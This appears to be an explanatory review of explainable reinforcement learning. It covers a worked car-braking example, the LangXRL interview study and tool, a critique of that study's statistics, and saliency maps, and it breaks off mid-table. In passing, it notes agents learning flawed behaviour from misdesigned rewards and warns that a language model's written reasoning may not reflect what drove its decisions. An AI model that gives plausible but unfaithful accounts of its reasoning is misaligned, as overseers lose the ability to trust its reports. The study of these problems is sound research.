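# Designing explanations of reinforcement learning agents around what users need

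## Reinforcement learning agents and the people who need them explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Researchers have trained such agents to play Go and video games, control robots, drive simulated cars and recommend medical treatments. Training usually produces a neural network, and even the people who build the agent can't read its reasons from the numbers inside that network. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo startled both the commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, with the 37th move of a game. David Silver, a researcher at DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, reportedly had no insight into the move until he investigated the program's calculations (Dazeley, Vamplew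 and Cruz, 2021, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*).

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) aims to make this kind of learned behaviour understandable to people. XRL researchers usually start with something an algorithm can extract from the network and consider later who will use the result. User-first design starts with a person's task, such as repairing the agent or deciding whether to rely on it, and works back to what that person needs to know.

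### One braking decision

An agent drives a simulated car on a city street, with a pedestrian at the kerb ahead and another car in the next lane. Its possible actions are to brake, keep its speed or swerve, and it chooses one every second. The state is the situation at one time step, here the speed and position of both cars and the pedestrian. The policy, written π(a | s), is the learned rule that gives the action for each state, or the probability of each action. In this state, it might give braking a probability of 0.9 and keeping speed 0.1. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in a recorded drive.

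The reward function scores what happens. Suppose the designers award 1 point for every second at normal speed, deduct 1 point for hard braking and deduct 100 points for a collision, which also ends the drive. Training aims at the highest expected total, or return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

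We can see how action values determine the choice by setting γ to 1 and counting only the next ten seconds. Braking hard rules out a collision but incurs a 1-point penalty and loses three seconds of progress. Keeping speed carries a 5% chance of hitting the pedestrian, and swerving carries an 8% chance of hitting the other car. Any collision would happen immediately and eliminate all the progress.

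| Action | Progress | Hard braking | Collision | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 7 | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| Keep speed | 9.5 | 0 | −5 | 4.5 |
| Swerve | 9.2 | 0 | −8 | 1.2 |

So the agent brakes. Real agents don't store this calculation so neatly. In a common design called a deep Q-network, a neural network takes in the state and outputs a value for each action. Training moves each value towards the reward just received plus γ times the best value available in the next state. Over many drives, the −100 for a collision spreads back to the states that tend to precede collisions. The network outputs the 4.5, but it may not contain the 5% in any form a person could find. Other training methods adjust the policy's action probabilities directly, as Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) describe in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so some agents have no ready-made list of action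 values to show.

### Why one decision is hard to explain

A program that labels photographs handles each one separately, so a label can be explained by the parts of the picture that produced it. A reinforcement learning agent's next state depends partly on its last action, and Dazeley and colleagues treat this link between decisions as the main reason to study XRL separately. The car brakes because of what could happen in the next ten seconds, and a small change in what the agent expects can reverse the decision. If p is the chance of hitting the pedestrian, keeping speed is worth 10 − 110p points, which is more than the 6 points for braking once p falls below about 3.6%. An onlooker may therefore see the agent act differently on two nearly identical streets.

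An agent's decision can also depend on earlier events. A car seldom has access to the full state and receives only a partial view, called an observation. If the pedestrian walked behind a parked van two seconds ago, an agent with memory may brake for someone who is absent from the current camera image, and an explanation that refers only to that image will miss the cause. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) write that opaque networks trouble developers more in reinforcement learning than in ordinary supervised learning because each decision depends on past observations and affects later decisions.

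The onlooker may also be wrong about the reward function. If the collision penalty were 50 points instead of 100, keeping speed would be worth 7 points, and an agent trained on the new scores would drive on with the same 5% risk. A passenger might conclude that the car had judged the pedestrian to be safe, when the designers had set the collision penalty too low. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight sanity checks to reward functions from earlier research on self-driving and found flaws in nearly all of them. It is therefore unsafe to explain a car's behaviour by assuming that it has the same goals as a sensible driver.

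One practitioner whom Wu and colleagues interviewed described a car that keeps its speed while a pedestrian crosses the road. The human driver needs to know whether the car has calculated that a collision is impossible or has failed to account for the pedestrian, but can't tell which from the driver's seat.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, draw on work in philosophy and psychology which holds that people who ask why something happened nearly always mean "why this rather than that?", even if they don't state the alternative. A good answer cites a cause that is present in the history of what happened and absent from the history of the alternative. If someone asks why a car braked, the answer is the pedestrian if they mean "rather than kept its speed", but the car in the next lane if they mean "rather than swerved". An explanation can therefore be true but not help the person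 who asked, because it addresses the wrong alternative.

Some faults in an agent's behaviour are visible only across many decisions. *BXRL* opens with a fleet of robotaxis that learned to brake unnecessarily hard near cyclists, which raised the risk of rear-end collisions. Any one of those stops might look prudent. Rachum and colleagues propose to define such a pattern with a behaviour measure, a function m that assigns a number to each policy. For the robotaxis, m(π) could be the average probability of hard braking over a fixed set of scenes in which a cyclist rides at a safe distance. A developer can then replace "Why does the car do this?" with "Why is m(π) high?" and compare the answers that different explanation methods produce. The paper does not include a working explanation method, and none of the existing methods it surveys lets users ask about a behaviour of their own choosing.

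### The developer's question and the passenger's

A developer, meaning anyone who builds, trains or debugs the agent, wants to know whether the hard stop is a fault and what causes it, because each cause needs a different repair. The distance sensor may underestimate distances, the collision penalty may be so large that the slightest risk triggers the brakes, or the agent may have been trained on streets full of reckless pedestrians.

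After writing *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark around faults of this sort. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* proposes planting known defects in agents, repairing each agent with guidance from an explanation method, and measuring how well it then performs. Candidate defects include a temperature sensor that reads five degrees too high, a cooling system trained on summer weather and then run in winter, and a discount factor of 0.3 where it should be 0.99. In the simulated car, that discount factor would give a collision three steps away less than 3% of its full weight, compared with 97% at the correct setting. The car would tend to brake too late even though its sensors and reward function were correct. The benchmark is still a design, with no results, but its list of defects illustrates the kinds of fault a developer has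 to tell apart.

The passenger is an end user, someone who relies on the agent, works with it or is affected by it, but did not build it. Passengers want to know whether the car will do this again and whether they should step in. They may have only a second or two to decide, and they cannot inspect the code. A sound mental model would help them, meaning a picture of how the car behaves that is good enough to predict it. They could then have appropriate trust, relying on the car where it is reliable and taking over where it is not.

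If a developer and a passenger both see the table of action values, the developer might notice that a 5% collision risk is far too high for a pedestrian who is standing still, and test the sensor. The passenger would learn that braking scored 6 and keeping speed 4.5, but not what to do at the next crossing. A plain warning that the car stops hard for anyone near the kerb and often misses people after dark would help the passenger far more, though the developer would learn from it only that something is wrong, not where.

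Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, make the same argument in general terms. They write that an explanation designed for finding faults helps a researcher but does not help end users calibrate their trust. They separate debugging, which happens before release or after a failure, from teaming, where people use explanations while working alongside an agent. They argue from these purposes and offer no experiment. Their argument does not rule out overlap, since a developer and a passenger could both learn something from being told that the car failed to detect the pedestrian. But a designer has to establish that an explanation serves both groups.

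### What the methods produce

A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why a robotaxi stopped at a kerb, and a global explanation accounts for how the agent behaves in general. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classified more than 250 papers and counted 176 works that explain whole policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of events. The robotaxi operator and the passenger who has just sat through an alarming half-minute both ask about a sequence of events, which the fewest works explain.

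The main families of method differ in what they put in front of a person:

- A surrogate model is a simple model, often a decision tree, that a programmer trains to imitate the policy so that people can read the imitation.
- A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most affect the agent's choice, which one well-known version finds by blurring each patch of the image and measuring how far the policy's output shifts.
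- Example clips show the agent at selected moments; the method HIGHLIGHTS looks for states with a large gap between the best and worst action values, which in the braking example is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8.
- A counterfactual explanation gives an account of what would have been different under other conditions, for instance that the car would have kept its speed had the pedestrian stood two metres further back.
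- A causal account traces how one thing brings about another, from the pedestrian's position through the decision to brake to the later arrival.
- Text puts the reasons into words, either by filling in a template or by generating free sentences.

Reward decomposition is a related method that splits each action value into the parts contributed by different kinds of reward, as in the middle columns of the table. This shows the trade-off behind a choice.

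Each family of explanation methods can mislead in its own way. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a surrogate explains an approximation of the policy rather than the policy itself. It may also fail in situations missing from its training examples. They consider saliency maps insufficient for explaining an agent because viewers come up with their own reasons why a highlighted region mattered. A model trained on explanations that people wrote while watching an agent can produce convincing text with no basis in how the agent decides, which may lead users to trust the agent more than they should. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that counterfactuals have so far been used in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

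Nearly all of this work concerns policies that output a move in a game, a control for a vehicle or a dose of a drug. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, including agents that call tools and run programs. Nobody has shown that the results of the user studies apply to these models, and Cheng and colleagues call the explainability of reinforcement learning for language models an open challenge. Unlike a game-playing agent, a language model can write out its reasoning, but *From Features to Actions* (2026) warns that such reasoning may be persuasive without reflecting what drove the decision. Researchers have begun to build separate methods for these agents. For example, *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) turns the log of an agent's run into a step-by-step report and a short narrative for end users.

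### Whether an explanation works for anyone

Researchers can measure some properties of an explanation without recruiting participants. The main one is fidelity, or how accurately the explanation reflects the policy. An explanation with high fidelity can still be incomprehensible. For example, a decision tree with ten thousand branches might copy the car's policy almost perfectly but be too large to help anyone.

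Finding out whether an explanation helps requires testing it with people, and researchers can use two kinds of measure. A task measure scores what people can do with the explanation against a right answer. For the passenger, a researcher could show twenty new street scenes, ask what the car will do in each and count the correct predictions. For the developer, the researcher could plant a fault and see who finds it. Gyevnar and Towers list other tasks, including naming the agent's overall goal, picking the change in the scene that would alter its action and, in teaming, the score that person and agent reach together. However, the next action may be easy to guess, and predicting it reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach a goal. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend a comparison condition without an explanation, to show how well participants do unaided.

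A self-report measure is people's rating of their own understanding, confidence, satisfaction or trust. It can show whether people would willingly use an explanation, which matters because an accurate explanation does not help if nobody uses it. It cannot replace measuring how well people perform the task, because people may feel that they understand an agent when they do not. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested four explanation methods in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* and found no correlation between participants' ratings of their understanding and their accuracy.

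Most XRL papers report neither kind of measure. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Puiutta and Veith complained that the field often neglected the human side and took too little from psychology and philosophy. Towers and colleagues report that the later, published version of Milani and colleagues' review found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers (about 22%). Saulières's survey, which first appeared in 2025, found that 55 of 238 papers (about 23%) included a user study of their method. These figures do not establish a trend in either direction, because Saulières collected papers partly from earlier surveys, including Milani's, and the two samples overlap.

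Human evaluation appears to be far rarer in explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. That figure comes from a search for terms such as "user experiments", which would miss studies described in other words, so the gap between 0.7% and the 22% for XRL is poor evidence that XRL researchers are more careful.

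Even the 22% figure overstates how much attention the field pays to users. Gyevnar and Towers observe that researchers who do recruit participants commonly favour self-reports, and that many claim success without testing the explanation on its intended audience or for its intended purpose. A user study can also come at the end, when the method is fixed and participants can only approve or reject it. Wu and colleagues instead interviewed practitioners about their goals and complaints before designing their tool.

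## LangXRL: interviews with developers and a tool built on what they said

Wu and colleagues interviewed ten people who work with reinforcement learning agents, sorted their complaints about existing explanation methods, and built LangXRL in response. The tool explains an agent's decision in one English sentence and lets the user change the agent's input. In a test with seven developers and seven end users, participants did better with LangXRL than with an older method, but flaws in the test make the size of the benefit uncertain.

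### Three reasons for wanting explanations

The ten interviewees, four women and six men with an average age of 31, all used XRL methods frequently. They worked on recommender systems, game AI, reinforcement learning research, a wind farm controlled by reinforcement learning, and autonomous driving. In 30-minute video calls, the researchers asked why they used XRL, which methods they used, what they thought of those methods and how they would improve them. Two researchers then separately labelled the themes in the transcripts and discussed their labels until they agreed.

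The interviewees wanted to detect abnormal behaviour so that they could correct individual bad decisions. One (P7) described how engineers watch the agent and pick out decisions that look irrational to a person. Another (P3) pointed out that it is hard to tell whether such a decision is a mistake or is correct but sophisticated. Commentators had the same difficulty with AlphaGo's 37th move.

The developers also wanted to assess an agent's limitations, meaning whole classes of situations it handles badly. For example, P10's self-driving cars kept colliding with other cars in roundabouts. The explanations suggested that the agent mistook roundabouts for ordinary intersections and could not find the traffic lights, so the team added a separate module for roundabouts.

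Finally, the developers wanted to help end users trust the agent appropriately. The example of the car that keeps its speed while a pedestrian crosses came from this part of the interviews. P6 added that if a decision has no reasonable explanation, a person can override it before it leads to a serious mistake.

Wu and colleagues interviewed no end users at this stage, so the goal of supporting end users reflects what developers believe those users need. Everyone in the sample already used XRL, so the interviews left out people who had tried it and given up.

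### Complaints about existing methods

Wu and colleagues grouped the complaints into simplism, parochialism, formalism and subjectivism. They then looked for a technical cause in the methods the interviewees had used. Each complaint comes from two or three people, and no interviewee appears under more than one, so the interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is.

Simplism means that an explanation summarises the agent's behaviour without the reasoning behind it. P7's tool just repeated what the agent had done in the last few steps. P2's tool explained easy decisions in games simplistically, for example that one unit attacked because it saw another. Its explanations of more sophisticated decisions were obviously wrong. It used a decision tree trained to imitate the agent's neural network, and Wu and colleagues blame the limited capacity of such surrogates.

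P2's tree came from VIPER, a method introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). VIPER labels a set of states with the network's actions for them, trains a tree on them, adds more states, trains again, and keeps the best tree. Each branch tests one feature, such as whether the pedestrian is less than 20 metres away. But whether a car needs to brake depends on both distance and speed, and the tree can only approximate that relationship in steps, using separate rules. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER for growing trees with so many nodes that people cannot work through them.

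A tree may also play well without behaving like the network. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a decision tree for the Atari game RoadRunner that outscored the network it was meant to imitate. The tree's fidelity was only 54.7%, so its rules would be a poor guide to the network's decisions.

Researchers are still trying to improve surrogates. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) compared trees with two kinds of linear model and found that trees generally did best. For Atari games, however, their surrogates use 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen, and those features have no names such as "ghost" or "pellet".

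A more powerful surrogate might have corrected P2's wrong explanations, but it would not necessarily have satisfied P7, because even a perfect tree gives only the conditions under which the agent acts, not what the agent stands to gain.

Parochialism means that a method works in some situations and fails in new ones. P4's tool for an Atari-playing agent worked on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, but not in all the games. It used the method from *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which groups similar states and maps how the agent moves between the groups, so people can see a decision in the context of what usually follows. The tool worked well only when yes-or-no features could describe the state. P1's tool for a recommender system gave wrong explanations for some items, and Wu and colleagues found that the tool had learned from only a few examples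 of the system's behaviour. P1 also said that a failure in a single roundabout made users sceptical about the agent everywhere else.

Formalism means that the output is too abstract or mathematical to use. P8 had to teach end users every time how saliency maps worked, and even people who knew the technique could not see how the highlighted elements influenced the decision. P5 worried that users without the patience or background to understand an explanation would simply believe it and rely on the agent too much.

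Although another developer's end users struggled with saliency maps, P5 had found one helpful as a developer. The map showed that an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II was focusing on useless background information. P5 suspected a misleading reward, changed the algorithm and solved the problem.

### Explanations learned from human commentary

Subjectivism means that an explanation reflects how a person would explain the agent's behaviour, which may differ from how the agent decided. According to P9's tool, a car had accelerated because the next traffic light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. P9 did not believe that the policy could reason like this and suspected that the car was going downhill. P6's tool gave similar explanations for two similar situations in which the agent took opposite actions. Wu and colleagues found that the tools that drew these complaints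 had learned from explanations supplied by human observers.

This approach goes back to *Rationalization* (2017), in which Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues asked 12 people to think aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They collected 225 pairs of actions and spoken reasons, and used them to write a grammar that could generate similar sentences for any move. They then trained a neural network, of a kind normally used to translate languages, to turn a game state and an action into a sentence. On moves held back from training, the network's sentences matched the correct grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map, compared with at most 20% for always choosing the most common rule.

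That test shows that the network learned to produce sentences like the players', but not that those sentences were true of any agent. Ehsan and colleagues wrote that a rationalization need not reflect the real decision process, and that people who need more accuracy may have to supplement it with other methods. They wanted fast, natural communication with non-experts. When 53 people ranked three robots that behaved identically, they were more satisfied with the one that gave rationalizations than with one that announced its actions or one that displayed numerical values.

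In a larger project, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected more than 2,000 explanations from 60 players, pausing the game after each move so the player could speak. They trained one explanation generator on a 7 × 7 window around the frog and another on the whole board. In one study, 128 people rated both generators' explanations above randomly chosen ones but below the best human ones. Another 65 people compared the two generators directly. Of these, 48 had more confidence in the agent when it used the whole-board version, and 15 when it used the window version. If a robot had just made a mistake, 46 would prefer the whole-board version's explanation and 17 the window version's.

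We cannot tell from these preferences which explanations were accurate. Human players made the moves in the rating study, so the explanations had no agent's policy to match. Ehsan and colleagues also found that a reinforcement learning agent could play Frogger well using only a limited window of the board. For such an agent, a whole-board explanation could mention a truck that the agent never saw. One participant preferred the more detailed explanations because they would help to fix a problem in the robot's reasoning, but those explanations gave human players' reasoning.

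Large language models have since made fluent explanations easier to produce. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) try to tie the text to the agent. They train a decision tree to imitate the policy, follow its branches for the current state, and have a language model put the resulting conditions into words. The language model invented fewer facts than when it received raw examples of the agent's behaviour, and the explanations helped people predict the agent's next actions. Zhang and colleagues also observed that laypeople had trouble spotting invented facts. Their method reduces the risk of subjectivism, but using the tree as a surrogate for the policy brings back the risk of simplism.

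### From the complaints to a design

Wu and colleagues drew four design strategies from the interviews:

- Reflect the agent's own reasoning truthfully, to reduce simplism and subjectivism.
- Present explanations in a form that is easy to understand, such as ordinary language, to prevent formalism.
- Make the method suitable for all situations and most reinforcement learning algorithms, to reduce parochialism.
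- Make the explanations interactive, so that users can choose what to investigate.

In LangXRL, the user watches a replay of the agents' behaviour, moves a slider to a time step and clicks on an agent. A sentence explaining that agent's decision appears below the replay. Sketches of recent time steps appear beside this sentence, joined to the decision by lines that are thicker for more influential steps. Clicking on a sketch opens a list of what the agent observed, with the important items in bold. If the user edits an item, the program recalculates what the agent would have done. Users who want less detail can press a play button to see explanations of only the important decisions.

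### How LangXRL builds a sentence

LangXRL starts by finding the objects in the agent's view. It uses Mask R-CNN, an image-recognition network that labels each object and produces a mask for it. The mask is a grid the size of the image, with a 1 for each pixel that belongs to the object and a 0 for every other pixel. LangXRL uses the mask to blank out one object, and then runs the policy again on the altered image. The influence of object i is the difference between the two sets of action probabilities:

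Iᵢ = D_JS( π(· | τ) ‖ π(· | τ₋ᵢ) )

Here τ is the history of observations up to the decision, and τ₋ᵢ is the same history with object i blanked out of the latest image. D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Measured in bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

D_JS(P ‖ Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

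M is the average of P and Q. H is the entropy of a distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, and equals −Σ p log₂ p over its probabilities p.

Suppose that the car from the earlier example can only brake or keep its speed, and that there is a parked car nearby as well as the pedestrian:

| Object masked | Brake | Keep speed | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Pedestrian | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 bits |
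| Parked car | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.004 bits |

For the pedestrian, the average distribution is 0.55 and 0.45, with an entropy of 0.993 bits. The two original distributions have entropies of 0.469 and 0.722 bits. Subtracting the mean of these two entropies from 0.993 gives an influence of about 0.40 bits, roughly a hundred times that of the parked car.

LangXRL builds an influence graph to take account of earlier events. Each layer is a time step, and each node in a layer is an object. LangXRL calculates how much each object influences the objects in the next layer, and connects two objects if the influence exceeds a threshold. In this graph, an object can affect the decision indirectly, through other objects.

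Imagine that a pedestrian stepped into the road two seconds ago and a cyclist swerved. The pedestrian's influence might travel to the car's decision by two routes:

| Route | First connection | Second connection | Most that can pass | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the pedestrian's next position | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Through the cyclist | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

LangXRL measures the pedestrian's overall influence by the maximum flow, treating each connection as a pipe whose capacity is its weight. Each route can carry only as much as its narrower pipe, so the maximum flow is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. The tool uses these values to decide which time steps and observations to highlight. Wu and colleagues justify the measure by intuition rather than a derivation, and it is unclear why influence should behave like a fluid.

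To write the sentence, LangXRL picks the object that most influences the decision and the object that the decision most influences. It then finds the heaviest path from the first object to the agent and from the agent to the second. In this example, the path through the pedestrian's next position has a weight of 0.70, against 0.30 for the alternative. Along this path, the pedestrian's horizontal position is increasing, which means the pedestrian is moving right. LangXRL uses this information to fill in a template with what the agent observed, what it did, and why. In the resulting explanation, the agent observed a pedestrian moving right, so it braked "to avoid the pedestrian".

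### What masking can establish

Masking tests the policy itself, which is an advantage over sentences learned from human commentary. If the probability of braking falls from 0.90 to 0.20 when the pedestrian is masked, those pixels affected the output. The result is harder to interpret, because masking leaves a person-shaped hole that the agent has probably never seen in training. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that the network's response to such an unnatural image may not be well defined. The car might treat the hole as an obstacle.

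Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, make the related point that if a fixed value replaces a missing feature, an agent cannot be expected to treat that value as "unknown" unless it was trained to. They instead average the agent's behaviour over the real situations that match everything still known. Suppose a pedestrian is present in 20% of the situations that match this street and speed. If the agent brakes with probability 0.90 when a pedestrian is present and 0.05 otherwise, the average is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. This method avoids strange images but requires an estimate of how often each situation occurs. Qian and colleagues adopted the same approach in 2026 because they considered simple masking unreliable.

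Masking one object at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose two pedestrians stand at the kerb and either one is enough to make the car brake. Masking one leaves the other, so the probability of braking stays at 0.90 and both pedestrians get an influence of zero. The parked car, at 0.004 bits, would then count as more influential than either pedestrian.

Beechey and colleagues describe an imaginary vehicle with the same kind of redundancy. It turns right if it can read either the direction or the distance on a road sign, and chooses at random if it can read neither. They use Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every combination of the other features. This divides the credit equally between direction and distance. The drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with every feature, so ten objects would need 1,024.

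The divergence also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an object made an action more or less likely. Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.60, and hiding a green traffic light raises this to 0.95. The light's influence is about 0.14 bits, even though it made braking less likely. If no other object had more influence, the template could report that the car observed a green light and therefore braked.

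The claim about purpose is the least well-supported part of the sentence. To find the result of a decision, LangXRL masks the agent and looks for changes in the other objects' behaviour at the next time step. This shows what would happen if the car were absent, but the user wants to know what would happen if it kept its speed. The influence formula also requires a policy for each object that the agent might affect. A pedestrian has no policy, and Wu and colleagues do not explain what they use instead.

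Even if LangXRL identified the result correctly, that result may not be the purpose of the action. Braking may also force the van behind to stop. If the van's behaviour changed more than the pedestrian's, the template would imply that the car braked in order to stop the van.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that an agent's action values do not in general reveal what outcome it intended. In their example, two routes both lead to a reward of 2 points, so an action value of 2 does not show which route the agent expects to take. LangXRL uses action probabilities instead of action values, but a 0.90 probability of braking does not show what will happen next either.

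Yau and colleagues solve the problem by recording more information during training. Alongside each action value, the agent learns a map of the future states it expects to visit. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its reward and adding the results gives the action value. In the first braking example, the map for keeping speed would contain an expected 0.05 visits to a collision, which multiplied by −100 gives the −5 in the table of action values. A developer could then see the risk the agent had learned to expect. The sum matches the action value exactly only for agents that store their values in a table, although the method also worked in experiments with neural networks. The method cannot be added to an agent after training, which would limit its use in a tool meant for most existing agents.

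Researchers can also test a claim about an agent's purpose by changing the situation. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a popular account is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. Atrey and colleagues found a saliency map that highlighted the tunnel, which seemed to support this account. When they mirrored the wall, the highlight did not follow the tunnel to the other side, so the agent had evidently not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

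A user could run a similar check with LangXRL's editing function by making the pedestrian walk away from the road and seeing whether the car still brakes. If it does, avoiding a collision is a doubtful explanation. A safer template would leave out the purpose and report only the result of the tool's comparison, which is that the car would probably have kept its speed if the pedestrian had been hidden.

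### The test with developers and end users

The seven developers in the test were four engineers, two graduate students and a professor. The seven end users used models that these developers had built. Each session lasted about an hour and covered two tasks. In the driving task, agents controlled 150 cars in a simulated town with 30 pedestrians. In the other, agents controlled a team of units in a StarCraft II battle. Participants used both LangXRL and a baseline, the rationalization method of Ehsan and colleagues. Because that method has no interface, Wu and colleagues presented its explanations as plain text.

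To test fault-finding, the researchers replaced the agent's decision at ten time steps in each task. Using LangXRL, the seven developers found 61 of the 70 planted driving faults, or 87.1%, compared with 66.2% for the baseline.

Each participant then took the place of one agent, using the keyboard to drive a car or control a unit for ten episodes while agents controlled the others. The idea was that people who understood the agents would work with them better.

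| Measure | LangXRL | Baseline | Difference in points | Relative gain | Gain in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted driving faults found | 87.1% | 66.2% | 20.9 | 32% | 20.9% |
| Successful driving episodes | 90.3% | 68.4% | 21.9 | 32% | 25.1% |
| StarCraft II games won | 65.2% | 51.5% | 13.7 | 27% | 16.9% |

The last two figures in the abstract match neither the difference in percentage points nor the relative gain. Some of the percentages are also impossible with the stated numbers of people and trials. A rate of 66.2% would mean finding 46.3 of 70 faults. If 14 people played ten episodes with each tool, none of the four success rates for driving and StarCraft corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 140. Missing or excluded trials could explain this, but Wu and colleagues do not mention any.

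Another error makes LangXRL look worse than it was. The developers reported the 61 planted faults and 33 other driving decisions as unexpected. Other practitioners also judged 27 of those 33 to be abnormal, leaving six false alarms. Wu and colleagues give a misidentification rate of 18.2%, which is six out of 33. But they define the rate as a share of all reported decisions, and six out of 94 is 6.4%. They do not give the counts behind the baseline's 30.7%, so readers cannot compare the tools on the corrected measure.

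The way the researchers planted faults probably favoured LangXRL. They changed the agent's action but left its policy intact, so the action no longer fitted what the policy was responding to. One participant noticed this kind of mismatch, reasoning that something must be wrong if LangXRL highlights a unit's low health but the unit attacks instead of hiding. But a real fault often lies in the policy itself, and an agent that has learned to attack when its health is low would produce no such mismatch. The 27 unplanted faults are better evidence that developers could use LangXRL to find real problems, but there is no equivalent count for the baseline.

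The baseline was also poorly suited to this task. Ehsan and colleagues designed rationalization to satisfy non-experts, and a system trained to justify actions may also produce a plausible reason for a planted mistake. Eleven of the 14 participants noticed baseline explanations that didn't match the agent's behaviour. This supports the complaint about subjectivism, but the test did not compare LangXRL with the decision trees or saliency maps that other interviewees had complained about.

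The study also did not separate the effect of LangXRL's explanations from that of its interface. One participant learned from watching the replay that the car would not brake below 3 miles per hour unless the light turned red, and said that the baseline lacked this information. The replay may have helped as much as the written explanations did. Giving the baseline the same replay, and adding a condition with the replay alone, would have separated the two effects. Rachum and colleagues include a condition without any explanation method in their proposed benchmark.

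Wu and colleagues do not report whether half the participants used LangXRL first. If everyone started with the baseline, practice alone could have improved their results with LangXRL, especially since they were learning to drive a simulated car with a keyboard. The sample was also small. Each developer accounted for ten of the 70 planted driving faults, so one unusually careful person could raise the detection rate by several points. The paper includes no significance tests to show how easily the differences could have arisen by chance.

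The evidence on appropriate trust is thinner still. Participants never had to choose between relying on an agent and overruling it. Instead, the end users rated whether they knew when the agent would work and how to collaborate with it, and gave LangXRL a median of 6 out of 7 against 5 for the baseline. That is a self-report measure, not a task measure. One comment does describe a useful warning: a participant learned that the cars always ignored a bicycle coming from the right, and planned to be very careful with the model. (Wu and colleagues attribute this comment to "P15", although only 14 people took part.)

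All 14 participants also rated the two tools on the four complaints:

| Complaint | Statement rated from 1 to 7 | LangXRL median | Baseline median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplism | Gives enough detail about the agent's reasoning | 5 | 3 |
| Subjectivism | Is consistent with the agent's behaviour | 5.5 | 4 |
| Parochialism | Gives reasonable explanations in most situations | 5 | 5 |
| Formalism | Is easy to understand | 4.5 | 5 |

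The study did not measure fidelity, and the consistency rating cannot replace that measurement. Participants could see what the agent did, but not how its policy arrived at the decision. One participant said that LangXRL truthfully reflected the decision process because it mentioned focused fire, a well-known winning strategy. This shows that the explanation matched an experienced player's expectations, which explanations learned from human commentary can also do.

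Participants rated LangXRL slightly harder to understand than the baseline, even though it aimed partly to prevent formalism. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the extra components that highlight the agent's history. Some participants did not know how to use the editing function effectively, and in long episodes users often did not know which item to change first. The researchers suggest showing the most influential factors first and recording each edit as a branch of a tree, so users can keep track of what they have tried. Rachum and colleagues cite the same difficulty as a reason not to assume interactive explanations are always better than fixed ones.

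## Saliency maps, reward bars and a structured review for people assessing an agent

One developer had told Wu and colleagues that end users struggled with saliency maps. A research group at Oregon State University had already tested saliency maps and bar charts of an agent's expected rewards on people with no training in AI. Neither display reliably helped people predict what the agent would do. The group then developed a review procedure to follow while studying an explanation, and it helped people find more of the agent's faults.

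### Making a saliency map

Perturbation saliency maps use the same kind of test as LangXRL's masking, but most hide small patches of the image instead of whole objects, so they don't need an object detector. A program repeats the test across the image and colours the places where hiding something made the most difference.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, hide each patch by blurring it. A grey square would also remove information, but it would add edges that the network might respond to. Blurring mainly makes the policy less certain about where things are. Their agents see a frame of 80 × 80 pixels, and scoring every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 blurred copies of each frame. The saliency of the patch around pixel (i, j) is:

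S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − zₐ′)²

Here zₐ is the network's raw score for action a on the original frame, and zₐ′ is its raw score on the blurred frame. A function called softmax converts these raw scores into action probabilities. For the car that can brake or keep its speed, the calculation might go like this:

| Patch blurred | Raw score, brake | Raw score, keep speed | Probability of braking | Saliency |
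|---|---|---|---|---|
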